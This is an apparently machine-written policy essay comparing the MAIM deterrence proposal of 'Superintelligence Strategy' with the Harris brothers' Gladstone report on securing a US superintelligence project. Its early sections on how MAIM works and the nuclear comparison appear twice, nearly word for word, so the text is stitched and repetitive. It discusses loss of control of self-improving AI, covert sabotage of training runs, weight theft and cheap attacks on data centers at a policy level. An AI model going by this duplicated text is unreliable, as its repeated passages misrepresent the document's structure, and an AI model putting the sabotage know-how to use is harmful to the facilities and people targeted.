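# Edouard and Jeremie Harris on sabotage, deterrence and the "Superintelligence Strategy"

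## The sabotage-deterrence proposal and the Gladstone report

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the spring of 2025, two groups of authors wrote about it as a national security problem, and both expected the United States and China to try to sabotage each other's attempts to build it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage would deter both countries from trying to build ASI, a condition they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded instead that the United States should get ahead and stay ahead.

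### How MAIM works

"Superintelligence Strategy" was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Lawfare podcast).

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with a state that watches a rival close in on superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can speed up every other kind of weapons research, which could give it one of two sizes of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the nuclear deterrent as well, perhaps by exposing the position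 of every missile submarine or by shooting down whatever the other side launched. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival. The watching state has reason to intervene in either case, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces.

Loss of control matters so much here because of the route by which the authors expect superintelligence to arrive. They call it an intelligence recursion: AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Their illustration is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labor sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full throttle would very probably lose control of it, and they worry that leaders would accept a double-digit risk of this sooner than come second. (For comparison,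 they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.)

The authors think a frightened state would have the means to act because AI projects are easy to attack. They write that an intelligence agency could spy on most AI companies with a single undisclosed software flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes it harder to detect a saboteur who corrupts the data or makes chips fail. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a threat. A rival could also strike during the long construction, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

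The authors arrange these options as a ladder. The second rung involves model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

| Rung | Example actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace chat, watching facilities, getting into staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making AI chips fail more often |
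| Overt cyberattack | Hacking a data center or its power plant so that the damage shows, deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or the power plants that feed them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once, threats against non-AI assets |

The model for the second rung is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. The authors expect a state to escalate when subtler measures fail, but they think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

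The last step turns sabotage into deterrence, which means preventing an action by making its expected consequences too severe. A government considering a bid for sole control of superintelligence has to assume that somebody will disable the project before it nears completion, since one sufficiently alarmed rival is enough. It would be committing enormous resources to something it could not expect to finish. In the best case, nobody attempts the bid, so no sabotage is needed. The Center for AI Safety says explicitly in its own summary of the paper, the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. They hold that it requires no lengthy treaty negotiation, only that governments recognize the situation they are in.

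### The nuclear comparison and the upkeep of the standoff

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which any nuclear attack would lead to the attacker's own destruction. Both involve a shared vulnerability that the parties have an interest in preserving. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers limited their own missile defenses because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By the same logic, Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that no one will fortify giant data centers. They add that MAIM would exist alongside MAD rather than replace it.

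Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation mainly in its timing and target. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack and devastates a society, while a "maiming attack", as the paper calls it, hits the AI project before the feared system exists. The threat of sabotage is easier to believe because a state can carry it out without automatically inviting its own annihilation. But it is also harder to use, because prevention depends on knowing roughly how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence. A government can badly misjudge that, whereas it can hardly overlook a nuclear strike on its cities.

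The paper's executive summary therefore calls the regime "potentially stable" and says that maintaining it could require care. The paper proposes that the AI powers spell out the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. It also proposes that they stop the smuggling of AI chips, because the threat of sabotage works only on governments that weigh consequences and would do little against an extremist group with a large stock of chips.

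"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes measures to limit the damage. It recommends that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by hacking, so that they have less reason to use missiles, and that they put large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a facility that only runs consumer chatbots. The paper suggests using AI inspectors, which could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complied, so that no trade secrets left the building, but it describes this idea as speculative. It also mentions a joint off-switch, which would let states disable projects together. Some of these measures seem to conflict, since a state that opens its data centers to inspection may also be showing a rival where to hit them.

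## The sabotage-deterrence proposal and the Gladstone report

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In spring 2025, two groups of authors wrote about it as a national security problem, and both expected the United States and China to try to sabotage each other's attempts to build it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage would keep either side from making the attempt, a condition they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) expected much the same sabotage but concluded that the United States should get ahead and stay ahead. The two groups thus disagreed about whether rivals' ability to ruin each other's projects produces a stable standoff or a fight for the lead.

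### How MAIM works

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote "Superintelligence Strategy". According to Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), in the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their argument with a state that watches a rival close in on superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can use it to speed up every other kind of weapons research, which could lead to one of two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel the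 nuclear deterrent as well, perhaps by exposing the position of every missile submarine or by shooting down whatever the other side launched. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival. The watching state has reason to intervene in both cases, so it doesn't need to know which one will happen.

Loss of control matters so much here because of the route by which the authors expect superintelligence to arrive. They call it an intelligence recursion: AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement. Their illustration is a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if all that labor sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a state that ran such a process at full throttle would very probably lose control of it, and they worry that leaders would accept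 a double-digit risk of this sooner than come second. (For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.)

The authors think a frightened state could easily damage a rival's AI project. They write that an intelligence agency needs only one undisclosed software flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes it harder to detect a saboteur who corrupts the data or makes chips fail. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and its owner would still have to worry about insiders and hackers. A rival could also strike during the long construction,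 or threaten something unrelated to AI.

The authors arrange these options as a ladder. Model weights appear on the second rung. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Rung | Example actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace chat, watching facilities, getting into staff phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs, making AI chips fail more often |
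| Overt cyberattack | Hacking a data center or its power plant so that the damage shows, deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or the power plants that feed them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once, threats against non-AI assets |

The model for the second rung is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. "Superintelligence Strategy" expects a state to escalate when subtler measures fail, and considers physical strikes probably unnecessary.

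The last step turns sabotage into deterrence, which prevents an action by making its expected consequences too severe. A government considering a bid for sole control of superintelligence has to assume that somebody will disable the project before it nears completion, since one sufficiently alarmed rival is enough. It would be spending an enormous amount on a project it could not expect to finish. In the best case, nobody attempts the bid, so nobody has to sabotage anything. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its own summary of the paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers, so governments only need to recognize that situation, not negotiate a lengthy treaty.

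### The nuclear comparison and the upkeep of the standoff

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any nuclear attack would lead to the attacker's own destruction. Both rest on a shared vulnerability that the parties have an interest in preserving. The superpowers limited their missile defenses under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By the same logic, Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that no one will fortify giant data centers. They add that MAIM would exist alongside MAD rather than replace it.

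Sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation mainly in its timing and target. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack and devastates a society. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls sabotage of a rival's AI project a "maiming attack". Such an attack comes before the feared system exists and hits the project. The threat of sabotage is easier to believe because a state can carry out at least the milder forms without risking its own annihilation. It is also harder to operate. A government can hardly overlook a nuclear strike on its cities, but it can badly misjudge how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, and prevention depends on getting this roughly right.

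In its executive summary, "Superintelligence Strategy" accordingly calls the regime only "potentially stable" and warns that maintaining it could require care. To reduce misunderstanding, it proposes that the AI powers spell out the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that neither side mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. It also proposes that they stop the smuggling of AI chips, because the threat of sabotage works only on governments that weigh consequences and would do little against an extremist group with a large stock of hardware.

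"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes ways to limit the damage. States should improve their ability to disable AI projects by hacking, so that they have less reason to use missiles, and should put large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a facility that runs consumer chatbots. The paper suggests using AI inspectors, which could examine code on site and report only whether the facility complied, without revealing trade secrets, though it describes this idea as speculative. It also mentions a joint off-switch, which would let states disable projects together. A state that opens its data centers to inspection, however, may also be showing a rival where to hit them.

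"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Competitiveness covers domestic chip manufacturing, military adoption of AI and similar sources of national strength.

### The case against a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this idea, and they also reject leaving AI developers entirely unregulated or relying on a voluntary moratorium. They expect a moratorium to fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and because no one could verify compliance.

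"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a Manhattan Project for AI as a compound in the American desert. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to send AI chips there, and would staff the compound with top researchers, a large fraction of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily spot it, and missiles could reach it. Because the project's stated goal would be a strategic monopoly, China would have strong reason to act before it succeeded. The paper argues that the plan works only if rivals do nothing to stop it, accepting either permanent inferiority or the risk that the Americans lose control of the AI and everyone dies.

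"Superintelligence Strategy" says that a US project to build superintelligence could fail even if it succeeded at some of the intermediate steps. In one scenario, the project escapes sabotage, outpaces China and keeps control of an intelligence recursion, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing treats Washington's attempt at a monopoly as a severe escalation. The paper considers extreme escalation the typical result of such a project, and human extinction the worst. These are judgments about how governments would behave, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

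### The Harrises and their report

Edouard and Jeremie Harris work at Gladstone AI, an AI and national security company that Jeremie co-founded. They trace their interest to 2020, when their technical background and conversations with friends at OpenAI convinced them that AI would become a security matter. Between 2022 and early 2024, they investigated the leading AI laboratories and publicized complaints from insiders who thought their companies' poor security was endangering the country.

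Their April 2025 report draws on another 12 months of work. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, people who had run cyber operations for governments, laboratory researchers and executives, data center builders and constitutional lawyers. They also spoke to dozens of congressional offices. In November 2024 they joined a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel who walked through a working AI data center looking for ways to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer this kind of evidence, which is the main reason to read the two side by side.

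It is also hard to check. The report identifies most interviewees only by a former job, such as "former Mossad cyber operative". Its 79 notes name only two private informants, Seth Demsey (on a vulnerable server component) and Hendrycks. The published version replaces many passages with asterisks, and the Harrises randomized the length of the gaps so that readers can't use it to guess the missing words. Some gaps hide attack techniques, which the interviewees asked them to withhold. Others fall where the argument about China most needs detail. For example, the Harrises say that a national project must develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" to stabilize relations between the powers, but the description of those capabilities is redacted. So is much of the passage on how the United States would delay Chinese progress.

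The Harrises ask what a government-backed superintelligence project would need to succeed. They say the country must solve the security problems "whether or not we launch a national project", and many of their recommendations, such as sharing threat intelligence with the laboratories, don't require one. They leave open whether to launch a project and whether the government should nationalize the laboratories, contract with them or only offer incentives. But they are hardly neutral about launching one, since they write of a historic opportunity and a closing window, and say that construction of a secure data center might have to begin within months.

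The Harrises largely agree with critics of a Manhattan Project on the facts behind their objection. Everyone the Harrises consulted thought a superintelligence cluster's power consumption would make it impossible to hide, and the Harrises expect China to respond by accelerating its own work and disrupting the American effort. They disagree with the critics about the alternative because they think a private laboratory that came close to superintelligence would draw the same sabotage. Deciding against a national project would therefore not remove the danger, in their view.

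### What the Harrises have said about MAIM

Jeremie Harris gave his fullest direct response before his own report came out. On March 7, 2025, in episode *#202* of Last Week in AI, the weekly news podcast he co-hosts, he called the paper a high-quality report and a great contribution, and agreed that each side has an incentive to knock out the other's training runs. But he said the paper did not reflect Gladstone's view of what a stable equilibrium would look like, and he expected the real one to be "quite a bit more unstable". He also had doubts about the nuclear precedent, since the Cold War had close calls and the world may simply have been lucky.

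His most specific objection was that MAIM depends entirely on the United States and China being able to see almost perfectly into each other's AI programs. He thought China might plausibly see that well into American laboratories, whose security he considered terrible, but that the United States certainly could not see that well into Chinese ones. If he is right, the threat of sabotage restrains the United States more than China.

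The strength of the objection depends on when the saboteur plans to act. Harris described rivals knocking out a project just as it was about to succeed, and a state that waits that long does need very good intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for quiet interference much earlier, such as degrading training runs, for which rougher intelligence might be enough. But acting earlier would mean more attacks on projects that were never a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume perfect visibility, and they propose espionage and inspections to improve it, but they do not say how much visibility would be enough.

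Harris also said that the paper needed input from the special operations and intelligence people who deal with American adversaries every day. He was criticizing the paper's evidence more than its logic, and he tried to supply the missing input in his own report.

The report itself adds little, since only two of its notes mention Hendrycks or the MAIM paper. In one, Harris and Harris cite the paper and remark, on the basis of private correspondence with Hendrycks, that mutual sabotage could lead to a "(potentially unstable)" equilibrium. The paper's own phrase is "potentially stable", and the note gives no argument for the change. In the other, they thank Hendrycks for the point that a model need not be lost when a data center is destroyed, if neither side is racing. Jeremie Harris did not return to the subject in the policy segment of the following week's episode, Last Week in AI's *#203*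 (2025), which dealt with deceptive reasoning in AI models and Chinese travel advice for AI executives. No further direct comment on MAIM by either brother has turned up, so anything more about their position has to be inferred from their wider case for an American lead.

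## How easily a state could sabotage an AI project

MAIM works only if states can disable each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy, and the Harrises agree that states can do it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point to exposed buildings, lax security and the supply of the best AI hardware, which powerful states could block for months or years. They add that fixing all these weaknesses quickly would take a developer so much time and effort that it would fall behind its competitors. The Harrises make much the same points and also estimate how little an attack could cost.

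### The data center visit

In November 2024, the Harrises toured a data center with former special forces and intelligence personnel. The site housed AI clusters for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. According to the Harrises, one former operator judged that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's head of security told them that repairs would take perhaps a year, and at least six months. They conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, or 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the facility's value. One operator said that simple add-ons would block the cheapest versions of the attack, but the team also found other critical weaknesses.

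Most of the harm comes from the wait for spare parts. Many critical components are back-ordered for years, so even minor damage can cause a long outage. The Harrises acknowledge that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. The six-month estimate therefore applies to an ordinary commercial site, and a national project with first claim on scarce parts might recover sooner.

These figures rest on the judgment of two unnamed people about one building. The Harrises redacted the details at the operators' request, and nobody has published a test. The head of security had little reason, though, to make his own site look fragile. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a 2025 podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, the brothers gave less cautious figures than they did in writing: a $10 billion facility and an outage of about a year. They may have been rounding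 up, or describing another site, since they visited more than one.

Independent support for the Harrises' claims is indirect. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* presents the cost of an attack and the length of the outage as the report's claims. In the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 percent of surveyed professionals name physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024 and ahead of ransomware. That suggests many professionals share the Harrises' worry, but it doesn't confirm how much an attack would cost. A former Pentagon official quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate* pointed to Iran's bombing of data centers in the Middle East. If he is right, at least one state has been willing to attack data centers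 openly, but this is little evidence about cheap covert attacks.

The low price of an attack causes a problem for MAIM, because states aren't the only ones who can afford it. Edouard Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that a smart person with some time and money could carry out the attack, so a state could use proxies and deny involvement. Near the end of the interview, he praised "Superintelligence Strategy" but passed on an objection to MAIM from his intelligence contacts. They don't believe a developer can set its security at a level that keeps out non-state attackers but lets states in, because states train and fund some of those groups and share most of their own techniques with them. MAIM seems to need such a level, since it calls for projects to stay exposed to rival governments while dangerous models stay out of the hands of terrorists.

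The number of potential attackers may also be growing. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that online threats to physically sabotage AI data centers had multiplied over the previous year, with motives ranging from environmental to religious.

The objection is weaker against the top of MAIM's escalation ladder. Edouard Harris himself said that a data center could do nothing about a cruise missile. A developer could fix the weaknesses that are cheap to fix, keep out most extremists and still be vulnerable to any state with long-range missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja advise only against hardening that could look like a drastic escalation, and a fix costing a few hundred thousand dollars would hardly look like one.

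But much stronger security would take away a rival's milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would rest solely on the threat of missile attack, which it considers dangerously unstable. The Harrises recommend security far beyond the cheap fix, which would push in this direction.

### Chinese-made parts and the difficulty of hiding

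A country that makes the parts of a data center can tamper with them before delivery. The Harrises write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. As evidence of actual tampering, they cite a news story about Chinese-made transformers. They also expect Chinese intelligence to try to infiltrate ASPEED, a Taiwan-based company that makes 70 percent of the world's supply of the small chips that monitor and manage AI servers. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years, and data center operators told the Harrises that some components have no supplier outside China.

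China could also do damage by delivering equipment late. The Harrises expect delivery times for generators, transformers and similar equipment to lengthen without explanation as China diverts the equipment to its own facilities. They think Americans would blame the delays on high demand or shipping trouble. TIME points out that if China disabled an American data center, it could also hold back the parts needed to repair it.

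An attacker also has to find the project, but its power consumption would reveal its location. The Harrises believe the United States could supply a single site with 3 to 5 gigawatts, enough to power 2 to 3 million American homes. Splitting the project among several states would not solve the problem, because the communication links between sites would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fiber, according to intelligence specialists who spoke to the Harrises.

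On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris was less sure that large projects would stay visible. He said satellites might spot a giant Chinese cluster today, but that new methods of training one model across many sites would make such projects harder to track, perhaps soon. A scattered Chinese project would presumably have the same vulnerable links as an American one, but the United States would first have to find them.

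Almost all the Harrises' evidence here concerns American facilities. No comparable team has published findings from a visit to a Chinese data center. MAIM, however, requires mutual deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines a world in which states restrain AI development by threatening sabotage, concludes that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other. In the interview, Jeremie Harris said that China can hold American infrastructure at risk but the United States cannot do the same to China. Edouard thought there were things the United States could do, but not enough.

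### Theft first, then sabotage

The Harrises' security sources expect China to use this advantage once an American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence. China would copy what it needs to reproduce the work, then sabotage the lab, probably in a way that it can deny, and give the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish. Some of these sources, including former National Security Agency officers who now specialize in AI security, told the Harrises that this was the most likely outcome on the current path. Edouard Harris said the lab's staff would see slow training and a lot of bugs, and might never realize that anyone had attacked them.

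The Harrises give more evidence for the theft in this forecast than for the sabotage. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights, and said that both went unaddressed for months. The Harrises offer no comparable case in which a state secretly spoiled a training run. For the forecast to come true, China would also need enough chips, and the Harrises cite the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek as saying that American export controls remain the main limit on Chinese AI. They add that a country with more computing power could get better performance out of the same stolen model, so theft alone might not put China ahead.

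Stealing a model's weights advances the attacker's own project and leaves the victim's intact, whereas corrupting a training run holds the victim back and gives the attacker nothing except relief from a threat. According to Harris and Harris, theft immediately erases the victim's lead in basic training, and puts the victim behind if the thief has made discoveries of its own. The thief also saves the money it would have spent developing the model.

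A state that steals from a rival and then sabotages it therefore ends up ahead, whereas a saboteur under MAIM only stops the rival from getting ahead. A state that only fears a rival would prefer to stop it early, but one that plans to steal does better to wait until the rival has done most of the expensive work. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, the possibility of theft can keep a desperate government from starting a war, but the Harrises see it as the way the United States loses.

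The Harrises' own scenario could lead to a conclusion close to MAIM's. If building superintelligence means handing it to China, an American government has even more reason not to build it. The Harrises accept part of this, saying that the United States should make progress toward superintelligence only after securing the work. But American restraint would not stop China from continuing alone. Under MAIM, the United States would then sabotage the Chinese project, but the Harrises doubt that it currently has the means.

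### Why a destroyed data center can lead to stolen weights

Security plans for AI often treat theft and destruction as separate problems. Harris and Harris criticize a widely cited 2024 report on protecting model weights for covering only theft. They argue that, in a race, a developer can't protect its weights from theft unless it also protects its data center from attack. Even if no one can steal anything from a site, a rival can still knock it out. The developer must then stop work or move to a data center that wasn't designed to resist state spies. It probably has no equally secure site to move to, because a new data center can take well over a year to build, and the teams studying whether existing ones can reach the necessary standard have so far concluded that they can't.

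In an example with invented numbers, the United States is four months ahead of China, both advance at the same speed, and an attack closes the only secure American site for six months. Moving the project takes one month.

| American choice | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for repairs | China works for six months undisturbed | US two months behind |
| Move to a less secure site | No theft and no further attack | US three months ahead |
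| Move to a less secure site | China steals the weights | No US lead |
| Move to a less secure site | China steals the weights, then closes the new site for six months | US six months behind |

If the United States waited, it would certainly lose its lead, because the outage is longer than the lead. Moving might save most of the lead, but it exposes the project to the sequence that the Harrises' sources fear. The third result is also optimistic, since it ignores anything China has discovered independently. If emergency powers got the secure site running again in three months, the United States could wait and still be one month ahead.

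### If neither side is racing

The Harrises credit Hendrycks with an important exception. The United States and China might each be trying only to stop the other from reaching superintelligence, perhaps because neither believes it could control the result. A destructive attack would then temporarily keep the victim from improving its best model, and perhaps from using it. But the model would survive, because it is relatively easy to keep a copy of the weights somewhere safe. In the example above, China would not be using the six months to catch up, so the American lead would still be four months when the site reopened. The United States would not have to move its work to a place where China could steal it.

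Much of the disagreement about MAIM comes from different assumptions about whether the two sides are racing. If neither is racing, both can leave their data centers exposed, because an attack would lose them money and time but not their relative position. In a race, any long outage could decide the outcome, so each side has good reason to harden its sites and attack the other's. *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down together. The Harrises believe the race is already under way, so they judge every vulnerability by how far it could set a side back in that race.

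Their evidence for that belief is suggestive at best. They point to China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, which they value at about $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. A government could spend that much on AI for ordinary economic reasons. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz suggested that Chinese companies don't appear to be racing, since they give their best models away. Jeremie Harris replied that no one knows what the companies are keeping on their servers. That is a fair answer, but it also means the Harrises can't be sure how hard China is racing.

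The exception also means that the threat of losing a data center may not deter a government whose weights are safe, because it can rebuild and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja report a similar objection from David Abecassis, who argues that an attack would not hurt a determined rival enough to make it give up. They answer that other states would respond to each new attempt with stronger measures, and that the rival would have to divert resources from research to protecting itself. But a government that expects repeated attacks also has a reason to build in secret or to strike first, and either would restart the race.

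## Retaliation, offensive operations and escalation

### Making attacks traceable

The Harrises don't think anyone can build a data center that a determined state couldn't damage. They have a more modest goal for American security, which is to establish with enough confidence to act who carried out an attack. They write that if the United States could attribute attacks on its AI infrastructure, it could credibly threaten to retaliate.

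On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris explained that a well-defended site forces an attacker to commit more people, money and equipment, and that a bigger operation leaves more traces. American intelligence would be looking for those traces, with staff inside the project and spies collecting information on China's plans against it. His extreme case was a cruise missile, which no data center could stop, but the United States would see where it came from and could respond. At the other extreme, a laboratory might never notice the quiet sabotage of a training run, in which case it could not respond.

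This is deterrence, but it deters a different action from the one that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors.

| | MAIM | The Harrises' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Action to deter | A bid for sole control of superintelligence | An attack on the American project |
| Threatened response | Sabotage of the project | Retaliation against the attacker |
| Timing of the response | Before the project succeeds | After the attack |
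| What a government must find out | How close the rival is to superintelligence | Who carried out the attack |
| Result if the threat works | Nobody makes the bid | The United States keeps building |

Some critics doubted that states could identify a saboteur or be relied on to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither attribution nor retaliation, because the risk of losing the project is a deterrent even if the victim wouldn't know whom to blame.

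The two threats also work against each other, though neither the Harrises nor Hendrycks and Khoja discuss this. MAIM relies on China's willingness to sabotage an American bid. If the United States convinced China that it would retaliate severely, China might hold back and the bid could go ahead. Each government would also see its own threat as the defensive one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, which makes sabotage a form of self-defense, while the Harrises treat the sabotage as the attack. After a Chinese strike on an American cluster, Washington would see retaliation as restoring deterrence, but Beijing could see it as a second act of aggression.

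Edouard Harris's account is most convincing for missiles, because hacking and sabotage by proxy groups are much harder to attribute to a government. If proxies are nearly as capable as states, as his intelligence contacts believe, better security would rule out amateurs but still leave several suspects. Training runs also often go wrong without sabotage, and a government that expected sabotage might mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate.

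### Answering small attacks

The brothers think the United States lacks both the evidence and the will to retaliate. In a 2025 interview on *The Joe Rogan Experience* (#2311), they argued that adversaries start with small provocations and move on to bigger ones if nobody responds. They also said that American officials fear any response could lead to nuclear war, so officials call an attack an accident before the public can demand retaliation.

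The brothers gave two main examples of what they saw as official timidity. In the first, emergency phone systems failed in four states at the same time, and officials called it an accident before, in the brothers' view, anyone could have investigated. The second was Havana syndrome, a set of unexplained illnesses among American officials, which they described as a series of attacks that moved from Cuba to Vienna and then to the United States. But the cause of Havana syndrome is disputed, and the brothers offered no evidence that anyone sabotaged the phone systems. Both examples show how hard attribution is at least as well as they show timidity.

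The Harrises propose responding to minor attacks, such as the cutting of an undersea cable, to prevent major ones. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris compared the great powers to Chicago gangs. A gang can't protect all its members, but it keeps the peace because its rivals know it will answer a killing with a killing.

The comparison works best when both sides can withstand each attack and expect to face each other again. A race to superintelligence might be different. The Harrises themselves think the winner could gain a permanent advantage and that a long outage could decide the race. Retaliation wouldn't recover the months the United States had lost, and China might accept heavy punishment if the attack let it finish first.

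### Delay, secure, then advance

Retaliation is only one part of what the Harrises propose. Their strategy for a national superintelligence project has three parts:

1. Actively delay China's progress toward superintelligence.
2. Secure existing American research against theft.
3. Advance toward controlled superintelligence, but only once the work is secure.

The Harrises put security before progress because faster work in a lab that China has penetrated would help China at least as much as it would help the United States.

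The case for delaying a competitor comes from the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. Edouard Harris argued on The Cognitive Revolution that a developer needs a lead over its nearest competitor to work out how to control its systems. It can get that lead by speeding up or by slowing the competitor down. Speeding up brings superintelligence closer and adds risk, so he thinks a government is forced to degrade its adversary's capabilities. He said "Superintelligence Strategy" was the first work to explain this clearly.

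This is an odd compliment, because Hendrycks and colleagues would use sabotage to stop any state from making a bid for dominance, while Harris would use it to extend an American lead. Extending that lead is close to the situation MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Redactions hide most of the delaying measures, but Harris and Harris write that the effort would cover many domains and use some of the national security agencies' most powerful capabilities. One unredacted measure is tighter export controls. Chinese companies get around American blacklists by setting up subsidiaries and shell companies, so the Harrises want lists of approved buyers instead. The chipmaker SMIC, for example, operated two factories joined by a bridge for moving silicon wafers, and only one was on the blacklist.

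Another possibility is political interference. The Harrises expect that senior Chinese officials may come to fear a superintelligence under Xi Jinping's personal control, which could lead to power struggles or even coup attempts. They suggest that the United States might exploit these divisions to disrupt the Communist Party's control over Chinese AI development. Such interference would go much further than export controls, so how dangerous a policy of delay would be depends heavily on which measures were redacted.

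### Offense from the start

The Harrises also want the project to practice offensive counterintelligence, operating against hostile intelligence services and their projects as well as guarding against them. They write that any version of a national project would need it. A dedicated team would look for threats inside and outside the project and act against them. These operations would use any new AI capability that could give the project more time, and the project would use intelligence about rivals to help decide which capabilities to build next.

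The Harrises came to this view partly because their defensive plans kept failing. On The Joe Rogan Experience, they recalled that every few days another specialist would praise the latest plan and then describe a completely different way to get in. They concluded that a defender can't find every weakness and has to keep the attacker busy.

The Harris brothers also argue that nobody knows whether a capability is real until they have used it against an adversary, and they say every top operator they interviewed told them this. On the podcast, they compared a state with untested weapons to someone who has read books about jiu-jitsu and challenges a trained fighter.

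The operators' agreement is good evidence that untested plans tend to fail, but weaker evidence that the operations would be wise, because people who have spent their careers on offense may underrate the danger of provoking a nuclear power. The Harrises also consulted specialists in nuclear deterrence, but the advice they report from those specialists concerns the chain of command.

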